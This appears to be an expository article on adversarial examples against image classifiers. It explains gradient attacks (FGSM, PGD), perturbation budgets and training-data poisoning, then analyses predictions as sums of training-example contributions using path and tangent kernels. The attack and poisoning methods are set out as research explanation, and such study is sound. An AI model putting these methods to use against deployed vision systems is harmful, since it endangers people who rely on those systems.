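# How adversarial perturbations defeat what a model learns from its training examples

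## Adversarial perturbations and what a model takes from each training example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. A classifier learns to do this from training examples, which are pictures with correct labels. Adversarial examples are a security concern. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the usual illustration of a stop sign altered so that a vision system reads it as a speed limit. Adversarial examples also raise the scientific question of what training examples do for a model if such a small change can undo it.

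The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed each pixel value by no more than about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. It labelled the static alone "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the "gibbon" label depended on the photograph and the static together.

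GoogLeNet was trained on ImageNet, which has many hundreds of labelled photographs for each of 1,000 classes, including pandas. Pixel by pixel, the altered picture is far closer to the original than one panda photograph usually is to another. Yet what the network learned from those correctly labelled pandas let it recognize the original but not the altered copy, which no person could tell from the original.

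### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the phenomenon and gave it its name. They searched for the shortest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier $f$ return a label $l$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The last condition keeps every one of the $m$ pixel values in the valid range, so the result is still an image. The exact problem is hard, so they solved it approximately. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change too small to see. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. When they added random noise to handwritten digits, so heavy that a person could hardly read them, the network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none of the adversarial digits correctly, even though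 the changes to them were more than ten times smaller.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports an experiment on the role of training data. The researchers split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two non-overlapping halves and trained small networks on each. They then made adversarial examples against one network and tested them on the others. When the changes were just large enough to fool the first network, they fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. With somewhat larger changes, this rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. A network of a different design trained on the same half as the first failed on 98% of the enlarged examples. The evidence is thin because it comes from three small networks, but it suggests that a shared training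 set makes an attack carry over better than a shared design does, and that some of the weakness does not depend on which particular images the model saw.

### Budgets and gradient attacks

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace it with a picture of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure it with a norm, a rule for giving a list of pixel changes a single size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

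*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the usual perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, as 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not equivalent, since changing all 3,072 pixel values in an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

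An undefended network has essentially no protection against perturbations of size 8/255. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured one that correctly classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 0% under attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack, so attacks still succeed on roughly a fifth of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

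The standard attacks use gradients. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel value goes up. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves each pixel by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

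$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Adversarial perturbations are so effective because thousands of tiny changes to the input, all pushing the output in the same direction, add up in a model that behaves almost linearly.

The iterated version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step pulls the image back inside the budget. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

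$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

They restarted this attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which suggests that it finds close to the worst that a gradient-following attacker can do. Stronger attacks can still lower accuracy a little further. One defended ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gets 79.1% of clean images right, 55.6% under the iterated attack and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks. Any published figure for accuracy under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, since a better attack than those tested may exist.

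### What one training example adds

Training runs on the same loss, with the roles of image and weights exchanged. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Gradient descent, the usual training method, holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower it. At each step it computes, for every training example in the current batch, the small change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example, and moves the weights by the sum of these changes:

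$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i, y_i),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. Every example adds its own push. A panda photograph pushes the weights towards higher panda scores for images like itself, and a photograph of a black-and-white dog may push the other way on many of the same features.

Since every step is a sum over examples, the finished model's output at any input $x$ can also take the form of a sum:

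$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x).$$

Here $f_0$ is the output of the untrained network, and $c_i(x)$ is the *contribution* of training example $i$, the signed amount it adds to the output at $x$. The size of the contribution depends on a kernel, a function that measures how strongly training on one input changes the output at another.

Contribution is easy to confuse with *influence*, which is how much a prediction would change if one training example were missing or carried more weight. Contribution describes the existing model, while influence depends on how the model would turn out if it were retrained. If the training set contains the same panda photograph twice, both copies affect the weights, and both may contribute a good deal to the output for a similar panda. But if one copy is removed and the model is retrained, the other will largely make up the difference, so each has little influence.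 An example can also have a small contribution and a large influence, because removing it changes the weights through which all the other examples affect the output.

Retraining once for every example is expensive, so researchers usually estimate influence with a formula. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, give it as

$$I(x^*,x') = -\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,x',y')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,x^*,y^*)$$

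for the effect on the loss at $x'$ of giving training example $x^*$ slightly more weight. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it accounts for the way the remaining examples would pull the weights to a new resting place. The derivation assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. To save computation Dhaliwal and Shintre drop $H$ and keep the plain product of the two gradients. That product measures what one more training step on $x^*$ would do to the loss at $x'$, so it is arguably nearer to a contribution than to an influence, though they offer it as a cheap substitute for the latter. Dropping $H$ rescaled the gradients of 1,000 MNIST training points by nearly the same factor, between 99 and 107.

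None of these quantities directly concerns pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes influence functions, which are used to find the training examples behind a prediction, from attacks, which are used to find an input change that alters the prediction, so connecting the two requires a further argument.

A *mode* is a peak of the data distribution, such as a cluster of similar images within a class. Close-ups of panda faces might form one mode and pandas lying in snow another. A model can learn to classify an example in a crowded mode from the many similar examples around it, but it may get an isolated example right only by *memorising* it. The memorisation score measures how much training on an example improves accuracy on that example. If models that trained on an image get it right 95% of the time, and models that trained on everything else get it right 15% of the time,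 its score is 0.8.

### Two places where a perturbation can act

The attacks discussed so far change the input to a model that has already been trained. Xiong and colleagues call these evasion attacks and distinguish them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) calls the two kinds "deployment-time" and "training-time" attacks.

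Perturbing a test input does not change a model's weights. GoogLeNet could still recognise the original panda after the attack; the perturbation only stopped it from applying what it had learned to one picture. If the training data is perturbed, the weights themselves change, and the model then misclassifies clean test images because it never learned what it needed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed that altering one training image can be enough to flip a model's answer on a chosen test image. Their model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they searched for a change to one of the 1,800 training images that would flip the model's answer after retraining. They allowed only changes too small to alter the stored 8-bit file. Some of the altered training images flipped several test images at once. Other work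 perturbs training data on a large scale to produce *unlearnable examples*, from which a model learns little that helps it classify clean images.

Perturbing training images can also be a defence. In *adversarial training*, the developer perturbs the training inputs to raise the model's current loss but keeps the correct labels, so that the model learns to classify perturbed inputs correctly.

### The hypothesis

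The idea is that a small adversarial perturbation makes the training examples that supported the right class contribute less to the model's output, or those that supported a wrong class contribute more, until the wrong class has the higher total.

Stated like that, the hypothesis risks being trivial. If the output equals $f_0(x)+\sum_i c_i(x)$, then any perturbation that changes the output must change at least one term. No experiment could refute this, because it is arithmetic. The hypothesis needs to specify *which* contributions change, and why such a small perturbation changes them so much.

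*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) uses a toy model to illustrate how adversarial perturbations could exploit what a model takes from its training examples. It studies linear predictors, which gradient methods starting from zero build as weighted sums of the training examples. In the simplest case, there is a single training example, with one informative coordinate of size $\sqrt{\gamma}$ and a block $v$ of $d$ irrelevant coordinates with total length $\sqrt{d}$. One training step gives a predictor that is a scaled copy of this example, including $v$. Including $v$ does little harm on random test inputs, because they rarely line up with it, but an attacker can deliberately perturb an input to line up with it.

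When $\gamma = 1{,}000$ and $d = 100{,}000$, the predictor with the best step size has a mean squared error of about 0.09 on ordinary inputs, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Typical inputs have length about 318, yet a perturbation of length 4 along $v$ moves the output by about 1.15, more than the standard deviation of the true label. A random perturbation of the same length typically moves it by about 0.004. The attack doesn't change the true label, which depends only on the informative coordinate, because it leaves that coordinate alone. The attack here exploits the accidental details of a training example, which training built into the predictor along with the useful part.

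Experiments are needed to tell whether anything similar holds in deep networks. It would be evidence for the account if attacks reduced support mainly from training examples in the input's own mode, and did so much more than random noise of equal size. Interventions would give stronger evidence. Researchers could remove certain examples, or train the model to keep a class's modes apart, and test whether it becomes easier or harder to attack as the account predicts.

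The hypothesis would be weaker if the change came mostly through $f_0$, which does not depend on the training examples, or if it spread so thinly over the whole training set that identifying the examples gave no information beyond what the weights already provide. It would also be weaker if a rival explanation predicted vulnerability without mentioning training examples, and Salvatore and colleagues propose one. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class occupy perhaps 20, so that every picture lies close to every class. The split-MNIST result of Szegedy and colleagues already rules out a version of the hypothesis that depends entirely on particular images, since some attacks still work when the training set is completely replaced, but it does not rule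 out a version based on patterns that many examples share.

Nobody appears to have published the hypothesis as a single claim. The closest work is Bell's doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024). Bell writes a trained network's output as its initial output plus one term per training input, then does the same for the gradient of that output with respect to the pixels. Gradient attacks use this gradient, so each training example makes a signed contribution to the attack's direction. Bell proposes decomposing attacks in this way and comparing them with "typical modes of variation within training data", meaning directions in which the data typically vary, but leaves the comparison to future work. Bell guesses that attacks come from sharp corners in the model's decision boundary, some of which remain because there are too few training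 data to determine the boundary.

Other papers make related claims. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) argues that targeted attacks use the same input gradients as training does, so a defence that removed those gradients would also remove the network's ability to learn. *Adversarial Attacks as Near-Zero Eigenvalues in the Empirical Kernel of Neural Networks* uses the trained network's kernel to describe adversarial examples as rare points with an unusual mathematical signature, but does not tally training examples for and against a prediction. Dhaliwal and Shintre reported that training points influence predictions on adversarial inputs differently than on normal ones, and used the difference to build a detector.

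## A prediction as a sum of contributions from training examples

Consider a classifier that separates pandas from gibbons with a single output $f(x)$, positive for panda and negative for gibbon. Its training labels $y_i$ are $+1$ for pandas and $-1$ for gibbons. We can write $f(x)$ as a sum over the training examples using only the chain rule and some care about step sizes.

### From one training step to the whole sum

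Let $l'_i$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's output there. For the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ it is simply $f(x_i)-y_i$, which is negative while a panda's score is too low and zero once the model fits the example. The gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is $l'_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$, so one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

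$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\sum_i l'_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

If the step is small, the output at any input $x$ changes by about the dot product of $\Delta\theta$ with $\nabla_\theta f(x)$:

$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\sum_i l'_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

This $K$ is the kernel. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ measures how strongly the output at $x$ depends on each weight, so $K$ is large when the outputs at $x$ and $x_i$ depend on the same weights in the same way. Training that raises the panda score of a panda $x_i$ then also raises the panda score of $x$. $K$ can also be negative, in which case training on a correctly labelled panda lowers the panda score of $x$.

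Similarity in this sense depends on how well the inputs' gradients align, not on how close their pixels are. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) points out that inputs can have closely aligned gradients even when they are far apart, and poorly aligned ones even when they are close together. A tiny change to an image could therefore in principle alter its relation to the whole training set, though the derivation doesn't show that it will.

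Adding up all the steps gives the contribution of example $i$:

$$c_i(x)\approx-\eta\sum_t l'_{i,t}\,K_t(x,x_i).$$

The loss derivative and the kernel both have a subscript $t$ because they change during training. An example contributes a lot if, for many steps, the model's output on it was far from its label and the kernel between it and $x$ was large. If each step uses only a random batch, example $i$ adds a term only at the steps whose batch contains it.

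The sum is approximate because $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ changes as the weights move. Making the steps infinitely small removes this error, as does tracking the change within each step.

### Path kernels, approximate and exact

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made the steps infinitely small. The sum over steps then becomes an integral over training time, and

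$$f(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i),\qquad K^{\text{path}}(x,x_i)=\int K_t(x,x_i)\,dt.$$

This looks like a kernel machine, an older kind of model that stores training examples and classifies an input by comparing it with each of them. Domingos concluded that a deep network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and that using the network amounts to comparing the input with all of them at once.

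In an ordinary kernel machine, however, each $a_i$ is a fixed number. Domingos's $a_i$ is an average of $-l'_i over training, weighted by $K_t(x,x_i)$, so it depends on the input $x$. So does $b$, the untrained network's output. Domingos acknowledges this in a remark but argues that the $a_i$ still play much the same role as ordinary weights. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) object in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that the result is a collection of kernel machines, with no single kernel to analyse.

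The objection matters for adversarial examples because an attack moves $x$, which in Domingos's formula can change both the weight of a training example and its similarity to the input, and the two changes are hard to tell apart. The average $a_i$ can also become enormous, because $K_t$ may change sign during training and leave its integral close to zero. The contribution $c_i(x)$, which is the product of $a_i$ and that integral, has neither problem, so it is safer to ask how an attack changes contributions than how it changes weights or similarities.

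Bell and colleagues also dropped the infinitely small steps. Suppose that step $s$ takes the weights from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$. They treat this as a journey along a straight line, $\theta_s(u)=\theta_s+u(\theta_{s+1}-\theta_s)$, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. The training gradients stay fixed along the line, because gradient descent computes them only once, at the start of the step. The gradient at $x$ does change along the line, so they average it:

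$$f_{s+1}(x)-f_s(x)=-\eta\sum_i l'_{i,s}\left(\int_0^1\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_s(u))\,du\right)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta_s).$$

This holds exactly for steps of any size, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Adding up the steps gives exact contributions.

Bell and colleagues need two conditions to turn this into a true kernel machine. One is that the untrained network gives the same output for every input, which they arrange by setting the weights of its last layer to zero. Then $f_0$ is a constant that no perturbation can change, so any change in the output is a change in the training examples' contributions.

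The other condition is that the loss derivative stay constant throughout training. Bell and colleagues meet it with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the model's output is that log-probability, the derivative is always $-1$. This choice of output partly just moves the change from the weight to the kernel. An example that the model already classifies with confidence still adds less and less, because $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ shrinks.

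Their construction also applies different rules to training and test inputs, which keeps the kernel symmetric but makes it discontinuous where a test input coincides with a training input. In the later dissertation, Bell drops the symmetry. The result is no longer strictly a kernel machine, but it works for other losses too and still separates the contribution of every example at every step, which is enough for studying attacks.

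Bell and colleagues checked the formula on a toy problem with three clusters of points in 100 dimensions. With 100 integration points per step, the sum reproduced the output of a small network to machine precision. For a convolutional network on MNIST digits, they used 200 integration points per step to get a close match. A single point per step, which corresponds to the earlier path kernel, gave a poor match.

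In the toy problem, the contributions were not proportional to distance from the test point. Points near the boundary between classes contributed slightly more than others in their class, and the network still made confident predictions far from all the data. Bell and colleagues think that most of the sum reflects a general change in the network's internal representation, built from many training examples together. If this is also true of image classifiers, it is evidence against any version of the hypothesis in which a prediction depends on a few near neighbours that an attack removes.

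An adversarial perturbation hardly changes an input's distance from its nearest training example. Random noise of the same length changes that distance about as much and usually does no harm. This counts against Domingos's passing suggestion that deep networks are brittle because kernel methods in high dimensions do badly as that distance grows.

### One hundred perpendicular training points

A linear model shows how a small change to the input can shift the balance between contributions for and against a prediction without much reducing those in favor. Its output is $f(x)=w\cdot x$, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$. The kernel is therefore the dot product $x\cdot x_i$ at every step, as Domingos notes, so no approximation is needed.

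Take $n=100$ training points in $d=10{,}000$ dimensions. Each has length 100, and every pair is perpendicular. One step of gradient descent on the squared loss, from $w=0$ and with $\eta=1/d$, gives

$$w=\frac1d\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

For training point $j$, we multiply the output by $y_j$ so that a positive score means the right class. Since $x_j\cdot x_j=10{,}000=d$ and the dot products of $x_j$ with the other training points are all zero, the signed score is 1, and all of it comes from point $j$.

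The attacker subtracts $0.01\,y_j\sum_i y_i x_i$. The points are perpendicular, so the sum has length $\sqrt{100}\times100=1{,}000$, and the change has length 10. The signed contribution of point $j$ becomes

$$\frac1d\,x_j\cdot\Big(x_j-0.01\,y_j\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)=1-0.01=0.99.$$

The other 99 points each contributed nothing before and now contribute $-0.01$, so the total is $0.99-0.99=0$. Any larger step in the same direction flips the label.

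| Change made to $x_j$ | Point $j$ | Other 99 points together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Length 10, against the whole sum | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Length 10, directly away from $x_j$ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Length 10, random direction | about 1.00 | typically within ±0.01 | about 1.00 |

The successful attack leaves 99% of the support from point $j$ in place and creates a small amount of opposition from every other point. An attacker who tried to remove point $j$'s support instead would achieve almost nothing. Some of the opposing points have the same label as $x_j$. The perturbation moves the input slightly away from them, so their dot products with the input become negative and they count against their own class. We would miss this effect if we assumed that every same-class example supports the prediction.

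The same calculation works for any number of perpendicular points of equal length. The attacker subtracts $\tfrac1n y_j\sum_i y_i x_i$, which leaves point $j$ contributing $1-\tfrac1n$ and each of the others $-\tfrac1n$. The change has length

$$\frac1n\cdot\sqrt n\,\|x_j\|=\frac{\|x_j\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

The shortest change that takes the attacker to the boundary is therefore $1/\sqrt n$ of the input's length. That is 10% for 100 points and 1% for 10,000, the largest number of perpendicular points that fits in 10,000 dimensions. Training the linear model better would not help, because this $w$ already has the widest margin of any linear classifier through the origin that fits these points.

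The example is extreme because perpendicular points have nothing in common. The model has only memorised its training set, and would give a score of 0 to a new input perpendicular to every training point. Real pandas share features, so a panda's score normally includes contributions from many other pandas even before any perturbation. Still, the arithmetic shows that opposing contributions from many training examples can add up to change the label, even when each is very small.

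### Attacks computed before training

Something close to this linear picture holds for certain very wide networks. As a network's layers grow wider, with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, training has to move each weight less and less, and the kernel stays at its initial value. Researchers call this fixed kernel the neural tangent kernel. Write $\Theta(x,x_i)$ for it, $\Theta(X,X)$ for the table of its values between all pairs of training examples, and $Y$ for the list of their labels. After long training on the squared loss, and leaving aside the random output at the start, the prediction is

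$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y.$$

Here the weights $\alpha_i$ do not depend on $x$, so the objection to Domingos's formula does not arise.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this to compute attacks without a trained model. The gradient of the formula with respect to the pixels is also a sum over training examples, and the best one-step attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$ is

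$$x_{\text{adv}}=x-y\,\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\,\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_i)\Big).$$

The architecture determines $\Theta$ and the training set determines everything else, so an attacker who knows both can compute the perturbation for a given image before anyone has trained the network.

For the two-layer networks in their experiments the kernel has a simple form,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\left(\frac12-\frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\right)x\cdot x',$$

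where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two inputs in radians. It is therefore easy to put the 100 perpendicular points into such a network. The same change of length 10 now leaves point $j$ contributing about 0.96, and the other 99 contribute about $-0.49$ together, so the total falls from 1 to about 0.47. The label flips at a length of about 19 instead of 10. The network is more robust than the linear model because its kernel gives only half as much weight to a small overlap between nearly perpendicular inputs. But the length needed still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ when there are many points.

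Tsilivis and Kempe tested their attacks on finite networks of this kind, with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units. The tasks were classifying MNIST digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They trained each network with small steps for 100,000 passes over the data. Throughout training, the network's loss gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from the kernel formula. The precomputed attacks lowered accuracy about as much as attacks that used the network's weights, and in the end both brought it to 0%. Networks with different random starting weights had almost the same gradients.

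This is good evidence that, in this setting, the training set and the architecture determine the weakness and the random start hardly matters. It fits the split-MNIST result of Szegedy and colleagues, in which attacks transferred best between networks that shared training data. It is much weaker evidence for ordinary networks, because Tsilivis and Kempe chose the width and the learning rate so that the kernel would barely change. Their transfer experiment compared one-step attacks on two-layer networks, and they call for a deeper study across architectures, kernels and datasets. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) goes further, describing these attacks as almost as strong as projected gradient descent and as transferring well between types of model.

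They also regrouped the sum. An eigenvector $v_k$ of the table $\Theta(X,X)$ is a pattern that gives every training example a positive or negative weight, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the kernel expresses that pattern. The prediction splits into one part for each pattern:

$$f^{(k)}(x)=\frac1{\lambda_k}\,\big(\Theta(x,X)\,v_k\big)\,\big(v_k^{\top}Y\big).$$

Tsilivis and Kempe call each part a feature. They measured how well each feature classified images by itself, with and without an attack on it. Features with large eigenvalues tended to survive attack, and some made visual sense. For one picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues still predicted the class well, but they failed under attack and looked random to a person.

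The formula suggests that this is because the model has to divide by a small $\lambda_k$ to fit the part of the labels that lies along a weak pattern, which magnifies any small change in how $x$ compares with the training set. Gradient descent fits the strong patterns first, so a network learns its more robust features early and becomes more accurate as it adds fragile ones later.

Keeping only the robust features did not produce a good robust classifier. It gave some robustness on cars and planes, but on the ten MNIST digits, Tsilivis and Kempe could not get useful accuracy this way without losing the robustness again. Evidently the fragile part of the sum, which an attacker exploits, is also needed to classify clean images accurately.

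### Networks whose kernel moves

An ordinary network's kernel changes during training. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) follows a kernel along the whole training path because the weights can move far from where they started. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) reports that in several experiments the kernel changes quickly at first and then, well before the loss stops falling, changes only in scale. It treats the relevance of fixed-kernel theory to practical networks as an open question.

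The sum itself survives. Domingos's proof covered plain gradient descent with vanishing steps, whereas practitioners use random batches and optimisers that adapt the step for each weight. Guo and colleagues extended the formula to four such methods, including Adam, a very common one, at realistic step sizes. Their result describes the expected output, averaged over the random choice of batches, and leaves an error proportional to the learning rate. In a second paper, Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, work out the next term. For plain gradient descent it is

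$$-\frac{\eta}{2N}\sum_i\int l'_{i,t}\;\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}\,H_t\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\,dt,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Each example's contribution gets a correction that is largest along directions in which the loss curves sharply. Random batches add a further term that depends on how much the batches differ from one another. Both papers assume smooth networks, which formally excludes those built with ReLU, a very common component with a kink at zero.

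Exact contributions are expensive, because the calculation needs the network's weights at every training step and a gradient for every training example. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, took a cheaper route. They computed an approximate kernel from the finished network, fitted a new linear model on top of it, and read off the contribution of training example $i$ to class $c$ as

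$$W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+\frac{b_c}{N},$$

where $\kappa$ is the approximate kernel, $W_{c,i}$ is a fitted weight, and the second term shares out a constant equally among the $N$ examples. They then checked whether the substitute model ranked inputs by confidence in the same order as the network did. The two rankings were consistently correlated, including for ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and for BERT-base, a language model, on judging whether sentences are grammatical. That makes such substitutes reasonable tools for studying ordinary predictions. It does not make them reliable for studying attacks, since a substitute could rank normal images correctly and still get wrong the few directions in which the real network is weak.

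Bell used the exact formula to examine how a prediction depends on the pixels of the training images. For MNIST, about 94 of 784 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in this dependence, and for CIFAR-10, about 1,064 of roughly 3,000 did. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts shared many of these directions. Bell connected this overlap with how attacks transfer between models, but did not test whether attacks follow the shared directions.

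### What the sum does not prove

The sum is an identity, so it also holds for models that resist attack. Bell and colleagues note that after adversarial training, the sum runs over the perturbed images that the model saw.

Whether a model trained on the 100 perpendicular points is fragile or robust depends on its kernel. Suppose a second model uses the same points and labels but has a kernel so narrow that only the nearest training point contributes noticeably. Its output is still a sum over training examples. The points lie about 141 apart, so to flip the label of $x_j$ an attacker has to move it about halfway to a point with the opposite label, a distance of about 71, compared with 10 for the linear model.

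What matters is how the contributions respond to a change in the pixels. For a small perturbation $\delta$ the output changes by about

$$\delta\cdot\nabla_x f_0(x)+\sum_i\delta\cdot\nabla_x c_i(x).$$

In the linear example, each of the 100 gradients $\nabla_x c_i$ has length 0.01, and because they are perpendicular to one another, their sum has length 0.1. The attacker would have needed a much larger change if the gradients had cancelled, but a change of length 1 would have been enough to lower the score by 1 if they had all pointed the same way. Whether the contributions in a real network cancel or reinforce one another depends on its kernel and its data.

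Some measurements show that robust networks have different kernels. Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once normally and once adversarially, and tracked the kernel each time. Under adversarial training the kernel changed direction further and faster but settled within a few epochs, or passes through the data. Under normal training it kept growing and ended up orders of magnitude larger. They suggest that a robust model should be more conservative about treating two inputs as similar. But multiplying a network's output by a constant enlarges the kernel without changing any labels, so size alone is weak evidence. Their eigenvalue measurements are stronger evidence because they don't depend on scale. They show that the adversarially trained kernel concentrated more of its weight in its 20 strongest patterns, and such patterns tended to be robust in the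 fixed-kernel experiments. *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, by Loo, Hasani and colleagues, also found that adversarial training leads to a distinct kernel early on.

Contributions are also limited because they depend on a model's training history as well as its behaviour. Suppose again that a training set has two copies of one panda photograph, A and B, and that each training step uses one example and is large enough to fit it. If A comes first, fitting it makes the loss derivative at B zero, so B contributes nothing, and vice versa. Both orders produce the same final model, with the same adversarial examples, but the exact sum attributes the lost support to whichever copy came first.

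## How training blends examples into averages that are easy to attack

A linear model trained on the 100 perpendicular points is fragile because its kernel is fixed. A network with one hidden layer can fit the same points and be either fragile or robust, depending on its weights. Several theorems show that gradient training produces a fragile network even when there is a robust one that classifies every training example correctly.

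Most of these theorems concern two-layer networks of the form

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \phi(z)=\max(0,z).$$

Each term is a neuron. Its weights $w_j$ determine which inputs it responds to, its bias $b_j$ sets the threshold, and the sign of $v_j$ determines whether its output counts towards the positive or the negative class. The function $\phi$ is the ReLU, so a neuron is active only when $w_j\cdot x+b_j$ is above zero.

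### Margin maximisation

Suppose we train such a network on the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yN(x)})$. This loss keeps falling as the score on the correct side grows, but it never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, further training therefore keeps enlarging the weights forever. Doubling every weight and bias multiplies $N$ by four without changing its sign, so the labels depend on the direction in which the weights grow, not on their overall size.

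Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, proved that with vanishingly small steps this direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The quantity $y_iN(x_i)$ is the margin of example $i$. Finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1 is equivalent to finding the largest margin that weights of a given size can achieve, so researchers call this margin maximisation. It is an *implicit bias*, a preference that comes from the training method and is not written into the loss.

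If a linear classifier has a large margin, the training points lie far from its decision boundary, and it is as robust as a linear classifier can be. But a network's margin is measured relative to the size of its weights, so the boundary can run close to every training point even when the weights are small and the margin is large.

"Stationary" here means satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. A network can satisfy them without being the best solution. For a two-layer network they include

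$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad b_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\phi'_{ij},$$

where $\phi'_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is not (at the kink it can be anything in between). The multipliers $\lambda_i$ are never negative, and $\lambda_i$ is zero unless example $i$ has a margin of exactly 1. Each neuron's weights are thus a signed, weighted sum of the training examples that activate it.

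Putting these weights back into the network gives

$$N(x)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,(x_i\cdot x+1)\sum_{j\text{ active at }x}v_j^2\,\phi'_{ij}.$$

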